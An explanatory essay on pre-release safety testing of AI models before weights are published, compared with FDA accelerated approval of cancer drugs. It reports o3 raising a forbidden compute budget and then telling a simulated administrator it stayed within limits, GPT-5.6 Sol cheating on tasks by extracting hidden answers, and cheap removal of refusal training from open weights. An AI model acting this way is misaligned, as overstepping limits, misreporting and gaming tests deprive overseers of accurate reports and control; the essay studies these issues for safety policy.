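# Testing an AI model's safety in limited time before its weights are published

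## Short tests before a release that cannot be undone

Pre-release safety testing checks whether a new AI model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves badly when left to act on its own, and whether its protections against misuse hold. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and some invite outside groups to do more. It often has to fit into days or weeks. The developer can still repair a fault that the tests missed if the model runs only on its own servers, but once the model is online for anyone to download, no repair will reach every copy.

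### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

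An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it requests through an app, or from their own software through an interface called an API, and receive only its answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions, so open-weight is not quite the same as open source.

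Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers without a large budget can study the model and find its flaws. A small company can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and can run it on its own machines to keep sensitive data from third parties. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Determining whether a model is that capable requires testing it.

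Some safeguards against harmful use are part of the model itself. For example, a developer can filter texts about biological weapons out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and the downloaded model keeps the effects. Other safeguards run on the server, around the model. These include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and rules of use that the company enforces by cutting people off. A developer can bundle a filter with the weights, but users can trivially disable it, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

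Refusal training is released along with a model's weights, but it is easy to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), cites a team that removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. People also get around the safeguards of hosted models, often with only a cleverly worded prompt, but a host can screen the traffic and respond. NTIA found that such countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are published.

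### What the developer loses on publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights most obviously loses the power to recall the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people download models, can take one down. This slows its spread, and Bengio and colleagues regard it as a real barrier to casual misuse, but it does little against a motivated person, who may already have a copy or can find one posted elsewhere.

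An open-weight model is hard to update after release. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Meanwhile, every product built on the old weights inherits the flaw.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A hosting company has its own logs, but outsiders have to search for installations of open-weight models. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys did so for 293 days and observed thousands of installations, according to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters story carried by Aaj News. The firms warned that criminals could take over the computers running these models and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation, beyond the reach of the large platforms' security rules.

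Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because once the weights are published, the developer cannot make them private again, whatever it learns later.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures the most a model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. For example, the security firm Pattern Labs tested o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, on hacking challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy challenges, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that developers publish alongside a release. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, reports capability as a "time horizon", which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time.

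Time-horizon estimates can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of its numbers a robust measurement.

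A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, gave o3 a computing task with a budget of 100 credits, too few to finish, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, and when a simulated administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original budget. In a separate test, Apollo explicitly told o3 to sabotage another model. OpenAI treats that test as a measure of ability, because a model that follows an order to sabotage has not shown that it would do so unprompted.

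A safeguard test measures whether protections still work when someone tries to misuse the model. OpenAI tested o3 with harmful requests and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. The model avoided unsafe answers on 92% of the harder set of requests and on 97% of a published collection of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise has separate assessments of capabilities, safeguards and alignment. The alignment assessment covers much of what a behaviour test does.

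A high safeguard score is weaker evidence of safety for a model whose weights will be published than for one kept on a server, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguard. Evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability is more reassuring, provided that the testers also tried to train the model to acquire it.

### How long testers get

In June 2025 METR reported on six models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Much of the skill in a capability test lies in elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of, for instance by improving the scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

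METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, for a total of 1,048 runs per model. It estimated a time horizon of about 31 minutes for the newest DeepSeek model, with a range of 13 to 64 minutes. But METR warned that other scaffolds might elicit much better performance, which the range does not account for. All six models were already public when METR tested them, so a worrying result could not have prevented their release.

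METR's work on o3 took place before release and "spanned 15 days", according to OpenAI. METR's report gives "only three weeks", in a line miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The two figures may be measuring different things. OpenAI's summary of METR's findings also includes the caution that outsiders can give only limited assurances of safety from tests on a finished model.

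The blogger miclchen gathered every access period that developers and testers had made public, using an AI model to help with the research and spot-checking the results by hand. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
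| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | CAISI, its US counterpart | one week |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

METR confirms the GPT-4.5 entry in its list of publications. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Only GPT-5 in the table comes close to that. Many developers disclose no duration, so the table may not represent the industry.

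A short testing window seems to limit behaviour tests most, because testers often have to design new experiments for each model. As miclchen notes, Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but decided against any formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

Testers can also do less than the number of days suggests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps, which rules out large or thorough tests before launch. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors", but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. The UK institute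 had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so its findings could not lead Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Every model in the table is hosted, so its developer could still patch, restrict or withdraw it if a rushed test had missed something. Public figures for how long outsiders get to test an open-weight model before its weights are published are much harder to find, although a missed fault does the most harm in those models.

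### Two meanings of "short timelines"

Testers who complain of short timelines mean that they have too little time to examine a particular model. Elsewhere in AI, the phrase usually refers to a forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon. Neither implies the other. For example, a company could expect such AI within a few years and still give its testers six months.

The forecast and the accompanying race put pressure on testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, observed that even Anthropic was by then releasing models a month or two apart while outside testers got only days, and judged that "this is not enough time". Open-weight models have been moving even faster. Stephen Casper, in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, described a run of months in which a new model took the lead every few weeks. At that pace, a developer that tests for an extra month loses much of its time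 in the lead, and the delay looks even worse if it believes that far stronger systems are close behind.

More capable models also take longer to test, while the time available stays the same or shrinks. Axios reports that good tests of security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told the outlet that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them, so testers can't be sure how a model would behave outside the test.

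It is hard to say how much of the time pressure comes from the forecast of rapid progress. Testing periods have not steadily shortened. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. Expecting rapid progress also does not have to lead to rushed testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new model, even internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The reason given is that newer models may have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

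Until such a rule exists, developers will keep making release decisions with partial results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, called the findings from their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 preliminary and warned readers not to take them as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. Short tests yield findings like these, but a developer with weights ready to publish still has to decide whether to publish or wait. It needs to know which conclusions the early results can support, and how to show people who download the model or build on it how provisional the findings are. It also needs to decide what follow-up work would be useful, given that later studies may overturn a finding when the weights can no longer be withdrawn. Regulators who approve medicines on early evidence have been working on the same questions for decades.

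## What happened to drugs approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally asks for substantial evidence that a new drug works before approving it for sale. Gathering that evidence can take longer than a person with advanced cancer has to live. In 1992, after patients pressed for more flexibility, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early results, as long as it finishes the research afterwards. Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*), so most of the research on accelerated approval is about cancer.

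### How accelerated approval works

An accelerated approval rests on a surrogate measure, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Cancer patients care about how long they live and how well they feel, but a trial can take years to show a difference in survival. Companies therefore usually measure the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The FDA only has to consider the surrogate measure "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", and does not require proof that it does.

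The early trials are usually small. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined the main trial behind each of 133 cancer approvals. The median trial had 130 patients. Ninety were single-arm trials, meaning that every patient received the new drug and there was no comparison group. The main measure was the response rate in 112 trials and overall survival in only two.

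A single-arm trial can show that a drug has some effect, because malignant tumours do not usually shrink without treatment (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*). But it cannot show that patients live longer than they would have on an older drug. A tumour may shrink for a few months and then grow again, or the side effects may cancel out the gain. Naci and colleagues describe the link between the usual surrogate measures and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

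The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, such as treating one type of cancer that has come back after chemotherapy. A drug can have several approved uses, and the agency can withdraw its approval for one and leave the others in place.

After an accelerated approval, the company must run a confirmatory study to check whether the drug benefits patients. This is typically a larger trial that randomly assigns patients to the new drug or an existing treatment. If the result is good, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. Doxil was the first cancer drug to gain accelerated approval on a single-arm trial. The FDA approved it in 1995 for a cancer that affects people with AIDS, and converted the approval to a regular one after later trials confirmed the benefit.

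If the confirmatory study fails, or the company never completes it, the drug can lose its approval for that use. Companies usually give up the approval themselves after talks with the FDA or a poor review from its outside advisers. Tibau and colleagues found only two cancer drug cases that reached a formal hearing or appeal, including the 2011 withdrawal of bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer.

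The FDA can also reject early evidence. In September 2026 the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Merck withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the agency found the results of a mid-stage trial insufficient for accelerated approval, according to OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026).

### How often the early evidence held up

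Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, identified 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, each for one drug in one use, and analyzed the 46 that had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a drug as beneficial only if its confirmatory study showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Twenty of the 46 (43%) met that standard, 19 (41%) did not, and seven (15%) had no results yet.

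Among the 39 drugs with results, about half showed a benefit. The share falls to 43% when the seven drugs with pending studies are included, so the other 57% did not all fail. The paper's conclusion that most of the drugs "did not demonstrate" a benefit within five years covers drugs whose studies were unfinished as well as those whose studies went badly.

Leaving out the pending drugs may make the group's results look slightly better than they are, though, because good results tend to arrive sooner. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that among drugs that reached regular approval, those with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.15 years and the others took 3.70 years. They advise patients and doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign.

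The FDA converted 29 of the 46 approvals to regular approval, so at least nine became regular approvals without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In all 48 conversions in Liu and colleagues' wider sample, the FDA relied on survival in 19 cases, progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) in 21, and tumour response in seven. It converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory study.

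Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate measure. A confirmatory study that uses it can show that the early result was not due to chance, but not whether the drug helps people live longer.

Other studies have counted approvals over different periods. The samples in the table overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

| Study | Cancer approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
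|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 from 2013–2017 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 167 from 1992–2022 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 from 2012–2020 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) |
| Du and colleagues | 161 on single-arm trials, 1992 to August 2025 | 71 (44%) | 23 (14%) | 67 (42%) |

The last row has the lowest share of conversions partly because it includes approvals from 2023 to 2025, whose confirmatory studies have had little time to finish.

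A withdrawal does not always mean the drug was useless. Of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues examined, 12 were for lack of benefit and 10 for concerns about safety or effectiveness. For the other nine, there were never any confirmatory data. A confirmatory study can also miss the patients a drug helps. Romidepsin, a lymphoma drug, was withdrawn for one use after a failed study, although it seems to help people with a subtype of the disease that the study did not target.

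Some of the failures were partly predictable. Tibau and colleagues scored each early trial on a European scale of clinical benefit that covers survival, side effects and quality of life. Drugs with a low score had about 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal of other drugs, although the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. Drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumour had about a quarter of the odds of withdrawal of other drugs. Early evidence was more reliable when the effect was large and researchers understood why the drug should work.

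The timing of the confirmatory study also seems to matter. Among the withdrawn uses, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.81 years if the study had begun by the time of approval and 7.31 years if it had not. This comparison is weak because it covers only 31 withdrawals, and the counts in the two papers by Tibau's group imply that only about 12 of them belong to the slower group. The two groups also overlap a good deal, with the middle half of withdrawals taking 2.83 to 6.33 years in the faster group and 2.73 to 9.84 years in the slower one. Tibau and colleagues give no statistical test for the difference, and they leave out the 34 approvals that were still open, some of which may yet end in a slow withdrawal.

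There is better evidence for drugs that went on to regular approval. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time to regular approval was 2.78 years when the confirmatory study was already underway at the initial approval and 5.59 years when it was not, a difference too large to put down to chance. Companies that start early may still differ in other ways, such as having more faith in the drug. Starting early was also linked to fewer withdrawals, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. Starting early probably produces an answer sooner without making a favorable answer more likely.

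### Zepzelca

In June 2020 the FDA gave the drug Zepzelca accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had spread and had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The evidence was a single-arm trial that measured how often tumours shrank and how long the shrinkage lasted.

The first confirmatory study, Atlantis, failed. Patients given Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug did not live longer than those given the chemotherapy their doctors chose. In 2022 the FDA nevertheless rejected a petition to take Zepzelca off the market, reasoning that Atlantis had used a lower dose than the approved one and that patients had few other options, according to Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga*.

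A second study, LAGOON, removed the doubt about the dose by testing Zepzelca alone at the approved dose. It randomly assigned 724 people at more than 200 sites to that treatment, to a lower dose of Zepzelca with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or to standard chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells Zepzelca in the United States, announced the results on June 12, 2026. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The combination's median of 10.9 months was not a significant improvement over standard chemotherapy.

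In LAGOON, the estimated risk of death was 19% higher on Zepzelca alone than on chemotherapy, but the plausible range ran from 4% lower to 48% higher, so the trial did not prove that Zepzelca shortens lives. Zepzelca alone was also easier to tolerate, with severe side effects from treatment in about 35% of patients, against 64% on chemotherapy. But the company had to show that patients lived longer, and it had not done so after two large trials.

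Jazz gave two reasons for the disappointing result. The first was that LAGOON included patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, and their median survival was 7.1 months on Zepzelca against 10.3 on chemotherapy. But patients without such spread also lived no longer on Zepzelca (9.6 months against 10.7). The second reason was that the chemotherapy group did better than similar patients had in the past.

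That second reason points to a general weakness of single-arm trials. They have no comparison group, so regulators have to compare the new drug's results with older records. Du and colleagues found that 135 of the 161 American approvals based on single-arm trials relied on such comparisons. If ordinary care has improved since those records were made, or the new trial enrolled healthier patients, the drug will look better than it is.

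In August 2026 Jazz announced that it would ask the FDA to remove the use from the label, and the FDA withdrew the approval on September 30 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). This was three and a half months after the results came out, but more than six years after the approval. Zepzelca is still on sale. In 2025 the FDA approved it for a different use, as a maintenance treatment alongside the immunotherapy drug Tecentriq, after a separate randomised trial found that the combination cut the risk of death by 27% compared with Tecentriq alone.

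### What patients gained from early access

Cases like Zepzelca show the downside of approving a drug too soon, but if a drug works, people who could have taken it die while the confirmatory study is still running. Naci and colleagues tried to estimate how much longer patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, lived because they did not have to wait for regular approval. They looked at 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020.

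The researchers used insurance claims to estimate how many people took each drug for the approved use during the early-access period. That period ended when the FDA converted the approval to a regular one, when the use was withdrawn, or at the end of 2020. They then used survival figures from the trials to model how long these people would have lived with the new drug and with the older treatment. They counted the total difference through the end of 2022 as the gain from early access.

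An estimated 178,708 people received one of the drugs early, and together they gained about 76,164 years of life. That is an average of roughly five months each, but the gains were very uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68.4% of the total. In the model, 41 of the 90 uses produced no gain, and another 10 gave patients an average of at least half a year.

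About 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. That share grew over time, to about 26% in 2020. Nearly half of the patients took a drug for a use in which trials found no survival benefit, and many of those uses still received regular approval.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American health economists often regard $100,000 to $150,000 as good value for a year in good health. For each year of life gained, the melanoma drugs cost about $26,000 and the breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million.

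The breast cancer figure is so high partly because of how long each drug spent in the early-access period. Three of the six breast cancer uses lengthened life, and these moved to regular approval after an average of 16 months, so relatively few patients benefited from early access. The uses without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to reach a final decision. As a result, most people who received a breast cancer drug early took one that did not help them live longer. A slow confirmatory study does the most harm when the drug doesn't work, because more patients take the drug while the study runs.

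The total could be too high or too low. Naci and colleagues counted any difference in survival that favoured the new drug, even if it could have been chance, and counted harm from side effects only where it affected survival. Both choices may overstate the pathway's benefit. But they also stopped counting in 2022, when some patients still had years to live. A study sponsored by the drug industry estimated a gain of 263,000 years of life for the whole United States. Some of the gap must come from patients outside Medicare, but Naci and colleagues also object that the industry study left out 47% of the eligible approvals and relied partly on trials without random assignment.

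Even the lower estimate is a serious argument for acting on early evidence. If a regulator had insisted on survival data for every cancer drug, about 30,000 Medicare patients would have avoided a drug whose approval was later withdrawn, but the melanoma and lung cancer drugs that accounted for most of the benefit would have been delayed. Some people with advanced cancer will accept an unproven drug, while others would wait longer to be surer that it helps.

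### The 2022 reform and the studies still overdue

The pathway depends on companies finishing their confirmatory studies, and for a long time many were slow to start them. An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2022) found that 50 of the outstanding studies, or 42%, had started more than a year after approval or had not started at all. More than 10 years after approval, four still had not started.

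Companies had little reason to finish confirmatory studies quickly, because once a drug is on sale, such a study can lower its revenue but not raise it much. Naci and colleagues note that the prices of these cancer drugs do not rise accordingly when a study proves that they lengthen life. Recruiting patients also becomes harder after approval, because people who can get the new drug from their doctor may not want to join a trial that could assign them to the old one.

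In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory study be underway before it grants accelerated approval, or start within a set period afterwards. Companies must report regularly on the study's progress, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the study fails or the company does not carry it out properly.

The FDA followed this in March 2023 with draft guidance that favours randomised trials over single-arm ones. One option is to run a single randomised trial that supports accelerated approval with early tumour responses, then follows the same patients to compare survival. The company has a comparison group from the start and does not have to recruit a second set of patients after the drug is on sale.

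It is too soon to tell how much difference the law has made. Withdrawals were already getting faster before it. In the sample that Liu and colleagues studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Many approvals from before the reform are still unresolved.

*The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that an analysis of FDA data in September 2026 found hundreds of required follow-up studies of drugs and medical devices behind schedule. These include safety studies that the FDA orders for products with ordinary approvals. The problem dates back to at least 2007, when a law required the FDA to review its whole backlog of unfinished studies every year and report to Congress.

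*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, the KFF Health News version of Hilzenrath's article, describes Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Experts inside the FDA argued against approving it, partly because the company had supplied only "limited safety data". The agency approved it in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025, the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and in April 2026 it published a proposal to withdraw the approval.

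Liver damage was one of the side effects that the study was supposed to examine. The FDA had asked the right question when it approved the drug, but four years later the study was still far from producing an answer, and patients had taken the drug in the meantime.

Tavneos is not typical of every required study. In July 2026, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported on a review of 370 drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023. The review found 88 trials that companies were required or had agreed to run after approval, 76 of which were complete by the end of 2023. This finding and the KFF count could both be true, because the KFF count also covers devices and measures whether studies are on schedule, and a company can finish a study late. Companies published results from 94% of completed effectiveness trials but only 75% of completed safety trials.

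Regular approvals can also rest on surrogate measures. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Regular approval does not automatically require the company to run a confirmatory study. Accelerated approval at least formally acknowledges the uncertainty and makes the company responsible for resolving it, although drug labels often explain it poorly.

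### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer that tests an AI model for two weeks before publishing its weights is in a similar position to a company with a single-arm drug trial. Both use a quick measurement in place of an outcome that is slower and harder to observe. The developer measures the model's score on a set of hacking challenges rather than what criminals could do with it over the following year, much as the drug company measures tumour shrinkage rather than survival. In both cases, the organisation that pays for the tests usually wants to release the product and has less reason to keep investigating after release.

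Several lessons from the drug record apply to AI models. An early result needs a proper comparison, because the chemotherapy patients in LAGOON did better than old records had suggested. An AI model might be compared with models that are already public, tested at the same time and in the same way. A developer should prepare its follow-up study before release, while it still has a reason to cooperate. The follow-up should get closer to the real outcome than the first test did. Checking one benchmark with a similar one would be like confirming tumour shrinkage with progression-free survival.

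Drug failure rates, such as the 41% of cancer drugs that showed no benefit in their confirmatory studies, cannot be used to estimate how often reassuring AI tests are wrong. Drug regulators using this pathway do worry about side effects, as the Tavneos case shows, but they are mainly unsure whether a drug helps, and their usual error is to approve one that works no better than the alternative. AI testers are mainly unsure about harm, and they fear missing a dangerous ability. A response rate is evidence that a drug did something, whereas a reassuring AI test is often evidence that the testers tried to make the model do something and did not succeed, which may only mean that they did not try hard enough or long enough.

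Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. Someone with advanced lung cancer can weigh an unproven drug against the alternatives and accept the risk for a chance of living longer. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients there are put at risk without their consent. The best argument for accelerated approval is that the people who take the risk are mostly the people who stand to gain, and that argument is weaker for releasing model weights.

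The size of the worst mistake also matters more for AI. In medicine, three approvals produced most of the benefit, while the harm from any one bad approval was limited to the people who took that drug. With open-weight models, the harm could be concentrated instead, with most releases doing little and one doing a great deal. If so, the share of early findings that turn out to be right is a poor measure of whether the system is working.

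A drug also stays the same after approval, so patients receive the substance that was tested in the trial. Even small departures from the original trial's conditions made later studies of Zepzelca harder to interpret. The FDA discounted one failed study because of its dose, and the company blamed another partly on its broader mix of patients. People can change a model far more than that once its weights are published. They can train it further, connect it to new tools or remove its refusals. Tests of the original model may therefore be a poor guide to the models people make from it.

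The biggest difference is that the sale of a drug can stop, whereas someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. The FDA can tell a known manufacturer to end a use of its drug, and patients get the drug through doctors and pharmacists. Naci and colleagues note that some uses that have lost their American approval remain available in other countries, and that treatment guidelines do not always mention a withdrawal. But most new patients no longer receive the drug, and those already taking it need fresh supplies.

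A hosted model is much closer to a drug in this respect. Its developer could use something like accelerated approval by releasing the model on early evidence, continuing to test it, and withdrawing it if necessary. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot undo the release. It can still use the results of a confirmatory study to warn users, help defenders prepare and inform the next release.

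Medicine can tolerate a fairly high rate of mistaken early approvals because it can correct them, though slowly. A developer can't take back published weights, so it has to do more before publication. In particular, it needs to decide what to compare the model with, and which results would make it withhold the weights, before it sees any results and while a disappointing one can still change the decision.

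## Setting the comparison and the stopping rule before testing

Suppose a new model scores 52 on a set of hacking challenges, the best downloadable model scores 48, and the best hosted model scores 60. The developer can truthfully describe its model as 4 points above what people can already download, or as 8 points below what they can already pay to use. Most teams will prefer the second description when launch is a week away.

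Before testing starts, a developer can guard against this by writing down the question, the comparison model and the result that would stop the release. At that stage nobody knows which choice will favour publication, and there is less pressure from the launch date. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should fix their assumptions about misusers in this way, and compares the practice to the pre-analysis plans used in medicine and economics. Researchers who file such a plan commit to a method before they see the data, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. In the LAGOON trial, for example, Jazz had to show that patients lived longer on Zepzelca, so it could not substitute the drug's milder side effects for survival once the results came in.

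The plan also has to cover scoring. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how it scored cheating that a developer with a limit of 100 hours could have passed or failed the model based on that choice alone. Zhang raises a similar question about whether testers should give a model 5 tries at a task or 100.

A plan should also state what happens if the testers run out of time. Without a rule, people can easily treat an unfinished test as one that found no problem. If the weights must stay private until the test is complete, a tight schedule gives the developer a reason to start testing earlier.

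Setting a plan in advance should not keep testers from following up a surprising result, and a new and worrying result can always be a reason to delay release. But if the developer changes the plan in a way that makes release easier, it should record the change, the reason and who approved it.

### Marginal risk and red lines

Developers mostly choose between two standards, marginal risk and a red line. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A red line is a level of risk, set in advance, that a release must not reach, regardless of what other developers have published.

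The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal net risk if it only repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Withholding such a model would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool and protect almost nobody. Yet the framework also says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

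The result of a safety test depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices worked on biosecurity tasks. Those who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. The trial therefore estimates what the models added to internet search. To measure what a new open-weight model would add, a developer would need to give the comparison group the best model already available, because someone intending misuse can already download an older model.

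Red lines are closer to how older industries manage danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most of these industries estimate the risk that remains after precautions and compare it with a limit set in advance, using a fixed baseline. The limit applies to the total danger, which is also what matters to a hospital under attack, even if the attackers' model was only slightly better than the previous one.

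Many AI companies have adopted some version of a stopping rule. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Zhang describes such frameworks as sets of if-then commitments, which require a company to add certain protections or restrict access if a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns.

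Deciding where to draw the line is difficult. A line drawn at a test score is easy to check, but nobody knows exactly how much harm a given score corresponds to. A line drawn at a level of harm, such as meaningful help to a novice building a weapon, addresses the right concern but relies heavily on the judgement of whoever interprets the tests. Using marginal risk avoids some of this difficulty, because it is usually easier to tell which of two models is more capable than how dangerous either one is.

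### How small increases add up

Marginal risk has a weakness that shows up only over several releases. In this example, developers may publish any model that scores up to 5 points above the strongest downloadable one, which currently scores 40. The table compares this rule with a fixed limit of 55.

| Release | Strongest downloadable model beforehand | New model | 5-point rule | Fixed line at 55 |
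|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | Publish | Publish |
| Second | 45 | 50 | Publish | Publish |
| Third | 50 | 55 | Publish | Stop |
| Fourth | 55 | 60 | Publish | Stop |

The 5-point rule allows four releases that together raise the level from 40 to 60. The fixed line stops the third release because that model reaches 55. The strongest downloadable model therefore stays at 50.

The four releases could come from four companies, each looking only at its own small step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Companies also lack a shared baseline and tend to compare their models with those of competitors. Casper described a new open-weight model taking the lead every few weeks, so the four releases could happen in a short time.

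The drift comes from allowing an increase each time and then resetting the baseline. European transport regulation also judges new systems by comparison, but under the French principle GAMAB (roughly "overall at least as good"), a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Risk therefore cannot drift upwards across a series of systems that comply. An AI developer could also stop the drift by keeping the 5-point allowance but always measuring from the original 40, which amounts to setting a fixed limit just above 45.

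Those who favor judging marginal risk can reply that a fixed line may block a release that adds no risk. Suppose a less careful company ignores the line at 55 and publishes a model that scores 60. Another developer has a model that scores 56 and is unusually good at a minority language. The line keeps that model from the language's speakers, even though criminals can already download a stronger one.

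But two scores give little evidence that a release adds no risk, because the weaker model might be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune, or better at the one step where the stronger model fails. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison on release day also cannot show how much harm people will do later with modified versions.

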